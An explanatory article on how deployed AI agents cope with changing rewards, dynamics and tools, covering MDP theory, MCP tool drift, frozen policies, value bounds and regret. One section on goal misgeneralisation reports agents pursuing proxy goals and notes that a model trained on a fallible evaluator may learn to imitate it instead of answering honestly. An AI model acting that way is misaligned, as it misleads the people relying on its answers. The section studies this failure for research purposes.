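# How deployed AI agents adapt when rewards, user preferences and environments change

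## What can change around a deployed agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Some agents control machines such as robot arms. Others recommend films or match drivers with passengers. Language-model agents use a large language model to read requests in ordinary text and carry them out by calling software tools. Developers usually train an agent first, on recorded data or in simulation, and then deploy it, meaning they put it to work in its intended setting. Deployment can last for months or years after training ends. In that time, users change their minds, machines wear out, and other companies rewrite the software the agent relies on. Many of the terms for these changes come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards.

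### A traffic light as a decision process

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) uses the example of an agent that runs the traffic lights at a junction. At each step, the agent measures how full every lane is (the state) and sets how long each lane gets a green light (the action). Some cars clear the junction, others arrive, and the agent faces a new state. Nobody can predict exactly how many cars will arrive, so an action leads to each possible next state with some probability. These probabilities are the environment dynamics. A reward function scores each outcome; for the junction, it might be minus the number of cars left waiting. The policy is the rule that turns lane measurements into green times.

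States, actions, dynamics and rewards together form a Markov decision process (MDP), which textbooks write as ⟨S, A, P, R⟩. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward. From a starting state s, a policy π earns an expected total of

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Training searches for the policy with the highest V in every state. If the MDP is finite, at least one such policy exists.

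In this definition, P and R stay the same over time. Padakandla lists this among the assumptions under which standard learning algorithms converge on the optimal values. When it fails, the process is non-stationary. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) put a time index on every part of the process and call it non-stationary when at least one part that matters for decisions changes over time. Usually this is the dynamics or the reward, but the agent's sensors, its available actions and the effect of an action can also change.

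Whether something counts as a change depends partly on what the agent measures. Traffic at eight in the morning differs from traffic at noon, so a traffic-light agent that measures only the number of cars in each lane will find that the same green-light duration has different effects at different hours. If it also measures the time, the hour becomes part of the state and the dynamics are constant. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding the time t to the state turns any MDP with changing dynamics and rewards into a constant one that the agent observes only in part. In practice, this does little for an agent that has no experience of the times still to come. With or without time in the state, the changes need some regularity, because an environment that changes arbitrarily gives the agent no consistent signal to learn from.

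### Changed rewards and changed dynamics

Suppose the city decides that a waiting bus matters as much as twenty waiting cars. This changes the reward function, but green lights affect traffic as before. Now suppose a supermarket opens near the junction. This changes the dynamics, so the same green time leaves a longer queue, though queues are still equally undesirable. The old timings score worse in both cases, but the agent can reuse more of its past experience after the bus decision. Its records of how traffic responds to green lights are still accurate, and only the scores need recalculating. After the supermarket opens, the records are wrong, even though they were accurate when the agent made them.

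A robot's dynamics often change through wear. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, mention an industrial arm that repeats a single task while its joints degrade and its accuracy drifts. They also built a simulated case, the Rusting Pendulum, in which an agent must swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there. The reward at each step is −(θ² + 0.1θ̇² + 0.001A²), where θ is the rod's angle from upright, θ̇ its angular speed and A the torque that the agent applies. This formula stays fixed while friction at the joint grows over a run of 250,000 steps, until a push that used to raise the rod is too weak. The industrial arm's reward would change if, for example, a manager decided that precision now mattered more than speed. The arm's dynamics would stay the same, but different movements would earn high scores.

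For a film recommender, the state might be the genres a user has recently watched, and the action a list of suggestions. If the user tires of thrillers, suggesting one is worth less than before, which is a change in reward. If the service starts playing the next episode automatically, the same suggestion leads to an evening of one series instead of back to the menu, which is a change in dynamics. Changes in reward and dynamics are harder to separate here than in the robot example because the user is part of the recommender's environment, so a change in taste alters both how good a suggestion is and what the user clicks next.

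A language-model assistant acts mainly through tools, many of which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, document a change of dynamics in GitHub's MCP server, which lets an assistant manage source-code repositories. A call to create a repository that supplies only a name is valid in versions 1.3 and 1.4, but it creates a public repository in 1.3 and a private one in 1.4. A matching change of reward would occur if a user who used to want long explanations now wanted a single line.

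The reward function changes when the same request in the same situation deserves a different response. A new request alone does not change it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as R(s, a, g), where g is the current goal, such as the user's query. When an assistant finishes booking a train and turns to a spreadsheet, it receives a new g, which it can read, but R stays the same.

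### Where the changes come from

Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change after deployment, one of which is the agent itself. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content can shift what its users like (preference influence). At the ride-hailing company Lyft, each match sends a driver to another part of the city, which changes the matches available afterwards.

Dynamics also change for reasons outside the agent's control, such as the seasons, ageing hardware, market shifts and new regulation. Some of these changes come in cycles and others are unpredictable. Goals change too, when the people responsible for an agent revise what they want from it. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that on August 18 the company updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, with clearer principles on how assistants should relate to teenagers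 and handle false premises. The last source of change is novelty, meaning situations that training never covered. Behdin and colleagues consider novelty inevitable because the world is far more complex than anything an agent can represent. They single out rare events with severe consequences, which an agent may treat as impossible.

The four sources usually occur together. The authors consider novelty the main difficulty for Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles more than 400 million requests a day. For Lyft, they consider it to be the agent's own actions, and for robot policies moved from simulation to a physical machine, differences in dynamics. They see at least traces of the other three sources in every case.

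This is a useful practical checklist, but only part of it describes non-stationarity in the strict sense. A code-completion system can meet an unfamiliar library because its training was finite, even if nothing in the world has changed. And if Lyft's agent measured every driver's location, the drivers' movements would be part of the environment's ordinary dynamics. Behdin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by replacing the MDP with a "history process", in which the environment responds to the whole past sequence of actions and observations and no situation ever recurs exactly. This fits their argument that such agents should never stop learning. Khetarpal and colleagues more simply call a change passive if it does not depend on what the agent does, active if it does, and hybrid if it does only in part. For example, rust that builds up with age is a passive change, and an agent's influence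 on users' preferences is an active one.

### How a change unfolds and whether the agent can see it

How hard a change is to follow depends on more than its source, so Run and Ding also describe changes by their timing and visibility. Their survey covers agents that adapt through their context (the text and interaction history a model reads when it acts) while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

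An abrupt change, such as the city's decision about buses, has a change point, the moment when one stable period ends and another begins. Padakandla labels these points T₁, T₂ and so on, and the dynamics and rewards stay fixed between them. If no change ever occurs, the task is an ordinary MDP. A gradual change, such as rust, has no change point. Theorists often limit its speed instead, requiring any quantity f to change by less than a constant C times the elapsed time, |f(t) − f(t′)| < C|t − t′|. Recurring changes bring back earlier conditions. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a taxi-driving agent that meets a morning rush, a lunchtime and an evening rush every day.

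How a change unfolds over time determines what an agent should do with old evidence. After an abrupt change, it should discard the evidence quickly. Under gradual drift, it does better to give recent observations more weight. If conditions recur, it should keep the evidence, because this morning's traffic records will apply again tomorrow morning. Run and Ding also list two harder patterns: a steady arrival of tasks unlike any before, and changes that an adversary times to do harm.

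Changes range from openly announced to nearly hidden. The software library of the Model Context Protocol, for example, includes a message that a server can send to notify every connected program that its list of tools has changed. Without an announcement, the agent must infer the change from rewards or results, often over several interactions. Sometimes the evidence fits more than one explanation. A user who stops clicking may have new tastes or may be confused by a new screen. The evidence may also be unreliable, or arrive only after the agent has taken steps it cannot undo.

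Announcing a change to developers does not automatically inform their agents. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It gave developers a year's warning that it would remove its Assistants API, an interface for building agents, on August 26, 2026. Such notices go out by email and in documentation, so an agent that uses the interface learns nothing from them unless someone changes its code or instructions.

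Many tool changes come without notice. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical test calls to tools on 16 servers for 77 days. In every repetition from day 22 onward, the same seven tools gave responses that had drifted from the originals, though no recorded version number changed. Kim and Kang found changes that a tool's description does not reveal. In read-only mode, one release of the database connector DBHub lets a call alter the database and a later release rejects the same call, but the description that the model sees has no relevant difference. *REGAL* (2026), a design for agents that work with company monitoring data, uses the term "tool drift" for the mismatch that develops between a model's understanding of a tool and what the tool computes.

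A notice can also come too late to affect a call the model has already prepared. Kim and Kang had a model prepare a call under one version of a test tool, then changed the tool's default recipient while the call was waiting for permission. The tool sent a notice of the change, but the software did not update the call. All 12 such calls went to the new recipient.

Researchers know only roughly how often tools change. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested remote MCP servers on the hosting platform Smithery every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. This drop probably overstates the turnover among well-maintained commercial tools, since more than a quarter of the servers were already failing in the first week. They also traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of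 the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. These versions don't cover a fixed period, so they can't be used to calculate a monthly rate. Still, some of a language-model agent's tools will probably change if it runs for several months.

Run and Ding combine source, timing and visibility into a three-part label. An unannounced switch in reward that shows only in the feedback is "reward/abrupt/partial", and the daily rush hour would be "dynamics/recurring/partial" for an agent without a clock. Using these labels helps prevent overly broad claims about adaptation. For example, an agent that copes with an announced change of goal may only be following an instruction, which doesn't show that it could detect a hidden change in dynamics.

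### Training, then freezing

Most reinforcement-learning systems face these changes with a frozen policy, meaning that developers do not update its weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) after deployment. Behdin and colleagues call this practice "train-then-fix". Developers train a policy, freeze it, deploy it, and train again when performance falls below an acceptable level. Performance therefore follows a sawtooth pattern over time, declining after each deployment and rising again with retraining.

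Several well-known agents succeeded with policies that were frozen at deployment. TD-Gammon played backgammon this way, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and later systems steered stratospheric balloons and controlled the plasma in experimental fusion reactors. According to Behdin and colleagues, these projects succeeded because the environment was constant or easy to simulate, or because the deployment was too short or too local for much to change. Freezing does no harm when an agent has nothing left to learn, as with a checkers program that has provably solved the game. Cursor Tab, by contrast, is not frozen, and gets a new version trained on users' reactions about every two hours.

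Developers of language models freeze them too, and say so publicly. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a given model name never change and that any update ships under a new name. The guarantee does not cover request routing, safety classifiers or the logic that selects each word, and Anthropic warns that behaviour may differ slightly when these change. Developers also retire old versions. OpenAI has scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for removal on December 11, 2026, and recommends a newer model in its place. For a company whose agent runs on the old version, the swap is an abrupt change, though one announced well in advance.

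Cost is one reason developers do not update the weights as they go. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* that retraining a large model after every session would be prohibitively expensive. Fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions is cheaper but tends to erode the model's general abilities.

### What can still change inside a language-model agent

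A frozen model can still behave differently from one day to the next. Run and Ding write its policy as π_θ(a | o, C), where the probability of action a depends on the current observation o, the weights θ and the context C. With θ fixed, a different C can produce a different action. Chen and colleagues call everything around the model the "harness", which includes its standing instructions, its memory and the code that connects them, each of which changes in a different way.

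| Part | What it is | What changes it after release | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that the model learned in training | The developer releases a new model | When the operator switches to that model |
| Instructions | Standing text about the task and its limits | The operator, or a program that rewrites prompts | The next time the model reads them |
| Context | The text and history that the model reads when it acts | Every message and tool result | At the next step |
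| Memory | Stored notes from earlier interactions | Software that saves, edits and deletes notes | When a search brings a note into the context |
| Tools | Functions that the agent can call | The operator adds or removes them; their makers rewrite them | At the next call |
| Control code | The program that runs the model and passes on its calls | The operator, or in some designs the agent | At the next run |

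Methods for adapting an agent differ in which of these parts they change. Among those that Chen and colleagues compare, ReasoningBank stores lessons from past tasks in memory and retrieves the most similar one, GEPA rewrites a section of the instructions, and Meta-Harness can edit instructions, memory and control code. None of them changes the weights. Changes to the harness are easy to make and take effect at once, but the context has a limited length, so something must select which instructions, notes and recent events the model reads. If the selection includes an outdated note about how a tool works, the model can act on it even when its weights and instructions are sound.

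Tools belong partly to the agent and partly to its environment. The operator controls the agent's list of available tools, but each tool's maker controls what happens in the environment after the agent calls it. If the maker changes how a tool works, an agent can begin to create public repositories even though its operator has changed nothing about the agent.

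## Why does a policy that was best in training fail after a change?

A policy is optimal only for a particular MDP. The dynamics determine which outcomes to expect and the reward function determines how much each is worth, so a change in either can make a different policy optimal. A frozen policy keeps choosing the actions that were best before the change.

### A delivery robot and three changes

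Suppose a robot carries parcels across a building. Delivering through a short corridor earns it 10 points, but it loses 10 if it finds the corridor blocked. The corridor is open on 90% of trips, so taking it earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points. A slower detour is always open and earns 6. The robot cannot tell whether the corridor is open until it gets there, so training produces a policy of always taking the corridor. The developers then freeze this policy.

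Then builders start work nearby, and the corridor is open on only 60% of trips. This is a change in dynamics. A trip through the corridor is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, 4 fewer than the detour, but the robot keeps using the corridor.

Now suppose the builders never came, but the robot starts carrying glassware. It loses 50 points when the corridor is blocked, because the sudden stop breaks the glass. The corridor is open as often as before, so only the reward function has changed. A trip through it is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so the detour would again be better.

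Finally, suppose the cargo and the corridor stay as they were in training, but someone fits automatic doors along the detour, which makes it worth 9 a trip. The robot still takes the corridor and earns 8 when it could earn 9.

| Situation | Corridor is worth | Detour is worth | Loss per trip from keeping to the corridor | Blockages in the robot's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 trip in 10 |
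| Builders in the corridor | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 trips in 10 |
| Fragile cargo | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 trip in 10 |
| Faster detour | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 trip in 10 |

Only the builders' effect shows up in the robot's records. With fragile cargo, a monitor that still scores a blockage at −10 will report an average of 8 points and no loss until someone gives it the new reward function. With the faster detour, even a monitor with the correct reward function will not detect the loss, because the robot's own score has not fallen.

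A policy's score can also fall while the policy is still the best one. If the corridor is open on 85% of trips, the robot's average drops from 8 to 7, but the corridor still beats the detour, so retraining would change nothing. The two routes are equally good when the corridor is open 80% of the time. The useful measure is therefore the gap between what the policy earns and what the best policy would earn now. The sum of these gaps over a deployment is called the dynamic regret.

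### What the policy leaves out

The policy "take the corridor" contains the route chosen in training but not the figures used to choose it. Training would have produced the same policy whether the corridor was open 81% or 100% of the time, so nobody can tell from the policy how close the detour came to being the better route.

Some agents also store a value estimate for each route, such as 8 for the corridor and 6 for the detour. These estimates aren't enough to handle the fragile cargo, because a value of 8 could reflect frequent blockages with a small penalty or rare ones with a large penalty. An agent with a model of the dynamics also stores how often the corridor is blocked, which is one trip in ten, so it can recalculate the route's value using the new penalty.

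In a task with many steps, a policy can omit whole skills, as in the Rusting Pendulum, whose joint gets stiffer over time. Friction in the joint grew roughly with the square of time, plus some random noise. Behdin and colleagues trained the agent with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that continually updates its estimates of how good each action is. The agent learned throughout the run, with no resets. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a checkpoint of its policy and ran it without further updates. They repeated the experiment 30 times.

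On an ordinary pendulum, where friction does not build up, the later frozen checkpoints did as well as the agent that kept learning. The frozen policies got worse as friction rose on the rusting pendulum, while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The frozen policies could have pushed harder, since they had the same seven levels of torque as the learning agent, but they had learned when gentler pushes were enough and had not learned to use stronger ones to recover.

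Behdin and colleagues report these results as curves and give no figure for the size of the drop. They compare continual learning only with policies that had learned from the friction levels up to their checkpoint. A policy trained in advance on a wide range of friction might have lasted longer, and Behdin and colleagues say that tuning the learning rate might reduce the gap. The experiment is good evidence that steady wear can make a policy fail even if it was near-optimal when its developers froze it, but it doesn't show how quickly this happens to a real machine.

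### How large can the loss be?

The standard tool for limiting the loss is the simulation lemma, which compares what one fixed policy earns in two similar MDPs. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest change in expected reward in any state. Let ε_T be the largest change in the next-state probabilities from any state, found by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. Then, for any policy π and starting state s,

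|V^π_new(s) − V^π_old(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

Here γ is the discount factor from the definition of V. The fraction 1/(1 − γ) equals the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is the total weight of all present and future steps. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. A change in reward can lower the policy's reward by up to ε_R at each step, and adding up these weighted losses gives the first term.

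A change in dynamics can do more damage because its effects last. At each step, it can send the agent to a wrong state with probability up to ε_T/2. We halve ε_T because the sum of differences counts probability twice when it moves from one state to another. Once in the wrong state, the agent may lose everything it would have earned from then on, which is up to 1/(1 − γ). This can happen at any step, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) appears a second time. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) writes one of the two factors as V_max, the largest total reward an agent could collect.

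The delivery robot illustrates the difference. Suppose its points are rescaled so that a successful trip earns 1 point, γ is 0.99, and the corridor is always open. The policy is then worth 100. If every trip starts to earn 0.99 points, the policy is worth 99. If the corridor instead starts to trap the robot permanently on one trip in a hundred, the policy is worth only about 50. A detour that safely earned 0.99 points per trip would still be worth 99, so a robot that kept using the corridor would lose nearly half of what it could earn.

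For this trap, the standard formula allows a fall of 99, when the real fall is about 50. Lobel and Parr explain why it is so loose. The formula lets the same share of probability go astray at every step, and over a long run this adds up to more than the whole. But a robot that is already trapped cannot be trapped again. They derive a replacement that keeps track of the probability that nothing has gone wrong yet:

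|V^π_new(s) − V^π_old(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

This limit gives the correct figure for the trap, and a proof using a similar two-state example shows that no smaller limit would hold in general. For small changes, the limit agrees with the standard formula.

So far, these limits apply to one policy in two MDPs. For a frozen policy, the question is how far it falls short of the new best policy, and Lobel and Parr show that the answer is at most twice as much. Call the limit above B. The new best policy can be worth at most B more in the new MDP than it was in the old one. In the old MDP, it was worth no more than the frozen policy, which was optimal there. And the frozen policy can have lost at most B in the move. With the standard formula, the total loss is therefore at most

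2ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (1 − γ)².

The same pattern appears in tasks with a fixed number of steps H. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), the term for changed dynamics grows with H², so doubling the number of steps can quadruple this term.

These are all upper limits, and the actual loss is often much smaller. When the builders arrived, the corridor became worth 6 points less, but the robot lost only 4 compared with the detour because the corridor had started 2 points ahead. For some changes, the loss can be calculated exactly. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) does this for the case where a developer swaps the interface through which a model acts. If the policy was optimal before the swap, and the swap does not distort its preferences, the model keeps expressing the old preferences. The loss is the mismatch between those preferences and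 the new optimum, averaged over the situations the deployed policy reaches and multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

Small changes have small effects on the best achievable value. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) proves this with limits that contain the same factors, 1/(1 − γ) for rewards and 1/(1 − γ)² for dynamics. The best actions are less stable, and *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) points out that changing a single action can, in an extreme case, alter the best choice in almost every other state, which also makes a solution slow to recompute.

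These two results are compatible because the best action changes at the point where two options tie. When the corridor is open 79% of the time, taking it is now the wrong choice on every trip, but the robot loses only 0.2 points per trip on average. Counting a policy's wrong actions is therefore a poor way to measure the harm.

### What a frozen policy's own data cannot show

A change affects a policy's value only if the policy encounters it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that weights each change in dynamics by how often the policy takes the affected action in the affected state. If a robot never takes a detour, an improvement that makes the detour the best route has zero weight. The value of the robot's policy stays the same, but the best achievable value rises.

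Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. After a thousand trips through the corridor, the robot still has no records of the detour. Even when the records show a problem, they may not show how to solve it. The builders' work appears in them as a run of blockages, but it might have affected the detour too. If the detour were now worth only 1 point, the robot would be right to stay in the corridor.

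To find out whether the detour has improved, the robot has to try it sometimes, or someone else has to check it. Suppose the robot takes it on one trip in twenty. While the detour is worth 6 points, each of these trips earns 2 points less than the usual route, an average loss of 0.1 points over all trips. If the detour improves to 9 and the robot switches, it gains 1 point a trip. Whether the trials are worthwhile depends on how often such improvements happen and how long they last. Trials are harder to justify when a failed one could injure somebody. If the policy is frozen, the results are useful only if something outside it, such as an engineer or a memory system, can act on them.

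### When the policy learned the wrong goal

In the examples so far, the robot learned the right goal and the best way to pursue it at the time. Sometimes, though, training leaves the goal ambiguous. Suppose every parcel in training went to the office at the far end of the corridor. A robot that learned to find the recipient would earn exactly the same reward as one that learned to go to the far end. If the recipient then moves to another office, the second robot will still navigate well, but it will take the parcel to the old, empty office.

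This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy, a goal that matched the reward in training but no longer does. This can happen even when the reward function stays the same.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

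The agent's success rate alone would not have shown this, because a character running to the right collects many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, so the paper suggests that the small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

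More varied training can fix the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level could then find them anywhere.

But 2% is not a general rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied how common the revealing levels must be, meaning those in which following the proxy earns the agent less reward. Suppose these levels make up a share α of training and the maximum reward in a level is 1. An agent that always follows the proxy then scores at most α below the best possible average. In practice, training stops within some margin ε of the best score, so if α is no larger than ε, it can stop at a policy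 that follows the proxy. In two of the paper's three maze games, ordinary training produced agents that followed the proxy until about 10% of the levels were revealing. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

The proposed remedy lets a second program choose the training levels, favouring those in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that follows a proxy does badly on revealing levels, so it gets more of them. In a maze where a mouse must find cheese that is usually in one corner, every version of this method worked with 1% revealing levels. But the method depends on a good estimate of the best possible score, and in a harder game with keys and chests one version did worse than ordinary training. It also needs a simulator that can produce revealing levels, so it is much more useful against changes that designers can generate in advance than against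 changes nobody imagined.

The proxy an agent learns depends on the order of its training as well as its variety. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them on one goal and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were largely consistent even when unfamiliar, and the researchers could use a single score for each object to predict which of two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. Retraining an agent for a new goal may therefore leave some of the old one in place.

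It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to follow. Brown and Young's agents generally responded more to shape than to colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

The problem can also arise outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that it may occur in any training environment that is ambiguous between two goals. As a result, an agent trained on the verdicts of a fallible evaluator may learn to imitate the evaluator instead of answering honestly, even if every verdict in training was correct. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) studied a language model deliberately built to fail in this way. They found that training it on questions with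 one label cut its accuracy on identical questions with another label from 40% to zero.

### When a frozen policy is enough

Behdin and colleagues accept that a fixed policy is enough when the environment is simple enough for the agent's capacity and the available training resources, as in checkers, which has been solved. Even in checkers, whether a fixed policy is enough depends on the goal. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so a program that adapted to a weak opponent's habits might win more often than one that only guarantees not to lose.

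Few deployed agents have a solved task, but a frozen policy can still be good enough if its choices remain the best, or nearly the best, after the likely changes. The delivery robot's policy remains good enough as long as the corridor is open at least 80% of the time and nothing else changes. How much conditions can change before the policy stops being good enough matters more than its current score, and developers can calculate this margin before they freeze the policy if they know the penalties and probabilities.

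They can also widen it by giving the robot more to observe. Suppose a camera shows whether the corridor is open before the robot sets out. The best policy is to take the corridor when it is open and the detour otherwise, which earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 points a trip on average. The average falls to 8.4 when the builders are at work, but no other policy would do better. The fragile cargo makes no difference, because the robot no longer runs into blockages. When the detour improves, the average rises to 9.9, and the robot sees the improvement because it now takes the detour on one trip in ten.

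The frozen policy is therefore optimal before and after all three changes, because the designers knew that the state of the corridor would matter and gave the robot a camera to see it. The camera would not help if the recipient moved to another office.

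## How quickly can an agent notice a change and follow it?

The camera helps the delivery robot because the robot's designers knew what might change. Without that knowledge, the robot would have to learn about the change from its own results. This takes time because results are noisy. The corridor, for example, was sometimes blocked even before the builders came. An agent that reacts to every bad result will keep abandoning good policies, but waiting for certainty means continuing to use a bad policy in the meantime.

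### How much of the past to average

Many learning agents keep a running estimate of how good each action is. The simplest estimate is the average of all rewards so far, but an agent that uses it reacts more slowly to change as it gains experience. If an action has given a reward of 1 on each of 1,000 trials and then starts to give 0, the average after n more trials is 1,000/(1,000 + n), so it takes another 1,000 trials to fall to 0.5. If the action had given 1 for 10,000 trials, the same fall would take another 10,000.

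An agent can compute this average one reward at a time with the rule

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where the step size α is 1 divided by the number of rewards so far. If α instead stays at 0.1, the weight of every older reward shrinks by a tenth at each step. After 1,000 ones and n zeros, the estimate is 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 0.5 at the seventh zero, however long the good period lasted.

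An estimate that adapts this quickly stays noisy. If single rewards have variance σ², the variance of a plain average of n rewards is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a constant step size, the variance settles at ασ²/(2 − α). When α is 0.1, that is about 5% of σ², the same as averaging only the last 19 rewards. For an action that gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the estimate then has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the agent cannot reliably rank two actions whose values differ by 0.05. Setting α to 0.01 cuts the variance to 0.5% of σ², but the estimate then takes 69 zero rewards in a row to fall by half.

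Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of learner in a grid world with ten versions, each with its own walls and rewarding locations. At every step the version had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching, and the agents weren't told which version they were in. Both used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation, and both explored at random 15% of the time. One kept its step size at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the shrinking step size earned less reward on average.

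Abel and colleagues call this result unsurprising, since an agent that stops learning is left with the wrong policy after the next switch. They use the example to illustrate their definition of continual reinforcement learning as the problems in which the best agents never stop learning. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses only constant step sizes in its experiments for the same reason: a shrinking step size eventually makes the estimates move more slowly than the values they are meant to track. But a constant step size is not necessarily the best choice, because an agent that stored a policy for each of the ten grids and worked out which grid it was in might do better than one that relearns after every switch.

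### The price of following changes

How well could any agent do? Suppose a task lasts T rounds. In round t, the agent chooses a policy π_t, and f_t(π) is the average reward that policy π would earn in that round. The dynamic regret is then

Σ_t [ max_π f_t(π) − f_t(π_t) ].

If the environment can change without limit, no agent can keep this sum small. Theorists therefore fix a variation budget V, the total amount of change over the T rounds. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, measure the change between two rounds by the policy whose average reward moves most. Adding these changes up gives

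V = Σ_t max_π | f_{t+1}(π) − f_t(π) |.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a budget of 10 allows ten changes from one extreme to the other, a hundred changes of 0.1, or a steady drift of 0.00001 a round for a million rounds.

An agent can follow such changes simply by discarding what it has learned every H rounds and starting again. This has two drawbacks, which are easiest to see in a bandit. A bandit is a task with a single state in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked.

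The first source of lost reward is relearning. To tell apart two options whose average rewards differ by g, the agent needs about 1/g² trials. It loses g each time it tries the worse option, so it loses about 1/g in total. This loss grows as the options get closer, until H rounds are too few to tell them apart. That happens when g is about 1/√H, so the agent loses about √H per block in the worst case. With T/H blocks, the loss from relearning is about T/√H over the whole run.

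The second cost comes from stale evidence. If rewards move by a total of v during a block, what the agent learned at the start can be wrong by about v at the end, and this can cost about v in each of the H rounds. Over all blocks, the cost is about HV. The total regret is therefore about

T/√H + HV.

Shorter blocks increase the first term, and longer blocks increase the second. The two are equal when H = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then V^(1/3)T^(2/3). The exact minimum differs only by a constant factor. With a million rounds and a budget of 10, the agent should restart about every 2,150 rounds, and its regret will be about 21,500, constants aside. If nothing changed, it would not restart, and its regret would be about √T, or 1,000.

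No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) proves a lower bound that also grows as V^(1/3)T^(2/3). In the proof, an adversary divides the run into blocks of length H and sets up a new bandit at the start of each. With the numbers above, there are about 464 blocks of 2,154 rounds, and in each block one option is better by about 1/√H, or 0.0215. This difference is too small for the agent to identify before the block ends, so it loses about 46 in each block and 21,500 in total. The 464 changes of 0.0215 add up to about 10, which is the whole budget.

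For steady drift, such as rust, V grows in proportion to T, and so does V^(1/3)T^(2/3). An agent facing a drift of 0.00001 a round can therefore expect to lose about 0.02 a round for as long as it runs. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, point out that under gradual change the average loss can shrink to zero only if the environment settles down.

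A few large changes are much easier to follow than many small ones. Suppose ten abrupt changes use up the budget of 10, leaving L = 11 stable periods. An agent that restarted exactly at each change would have a regret of about √(LT), or 3,300. Wei and Luo note that no fixed restart schedule or fixed-length window achieves this rate. To reach it, an agent must find out when the changes happen.

An agent also rarely knows V in advance. Cheung and colleagues studied an agent that learns only from the most recent w rounds, where choosing w involves the same trade-off as choosing H. Without knowing V, the agent can set w to T^(2/3), which is 10,000 rounds here, but this is too long if V is 10. They also proposed a "bandit over bandit" method, which divides the run into blocks and uses a second bandit algorithm to choose w for each block based on how well earlier choices worked.

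| Change over a million rounds | How the agent responds | Regret grows as | Size here |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never restarts | √T | 1,000 |
| Ten abrupt changes | Restarts at each change | √(LT) | 3,300 |
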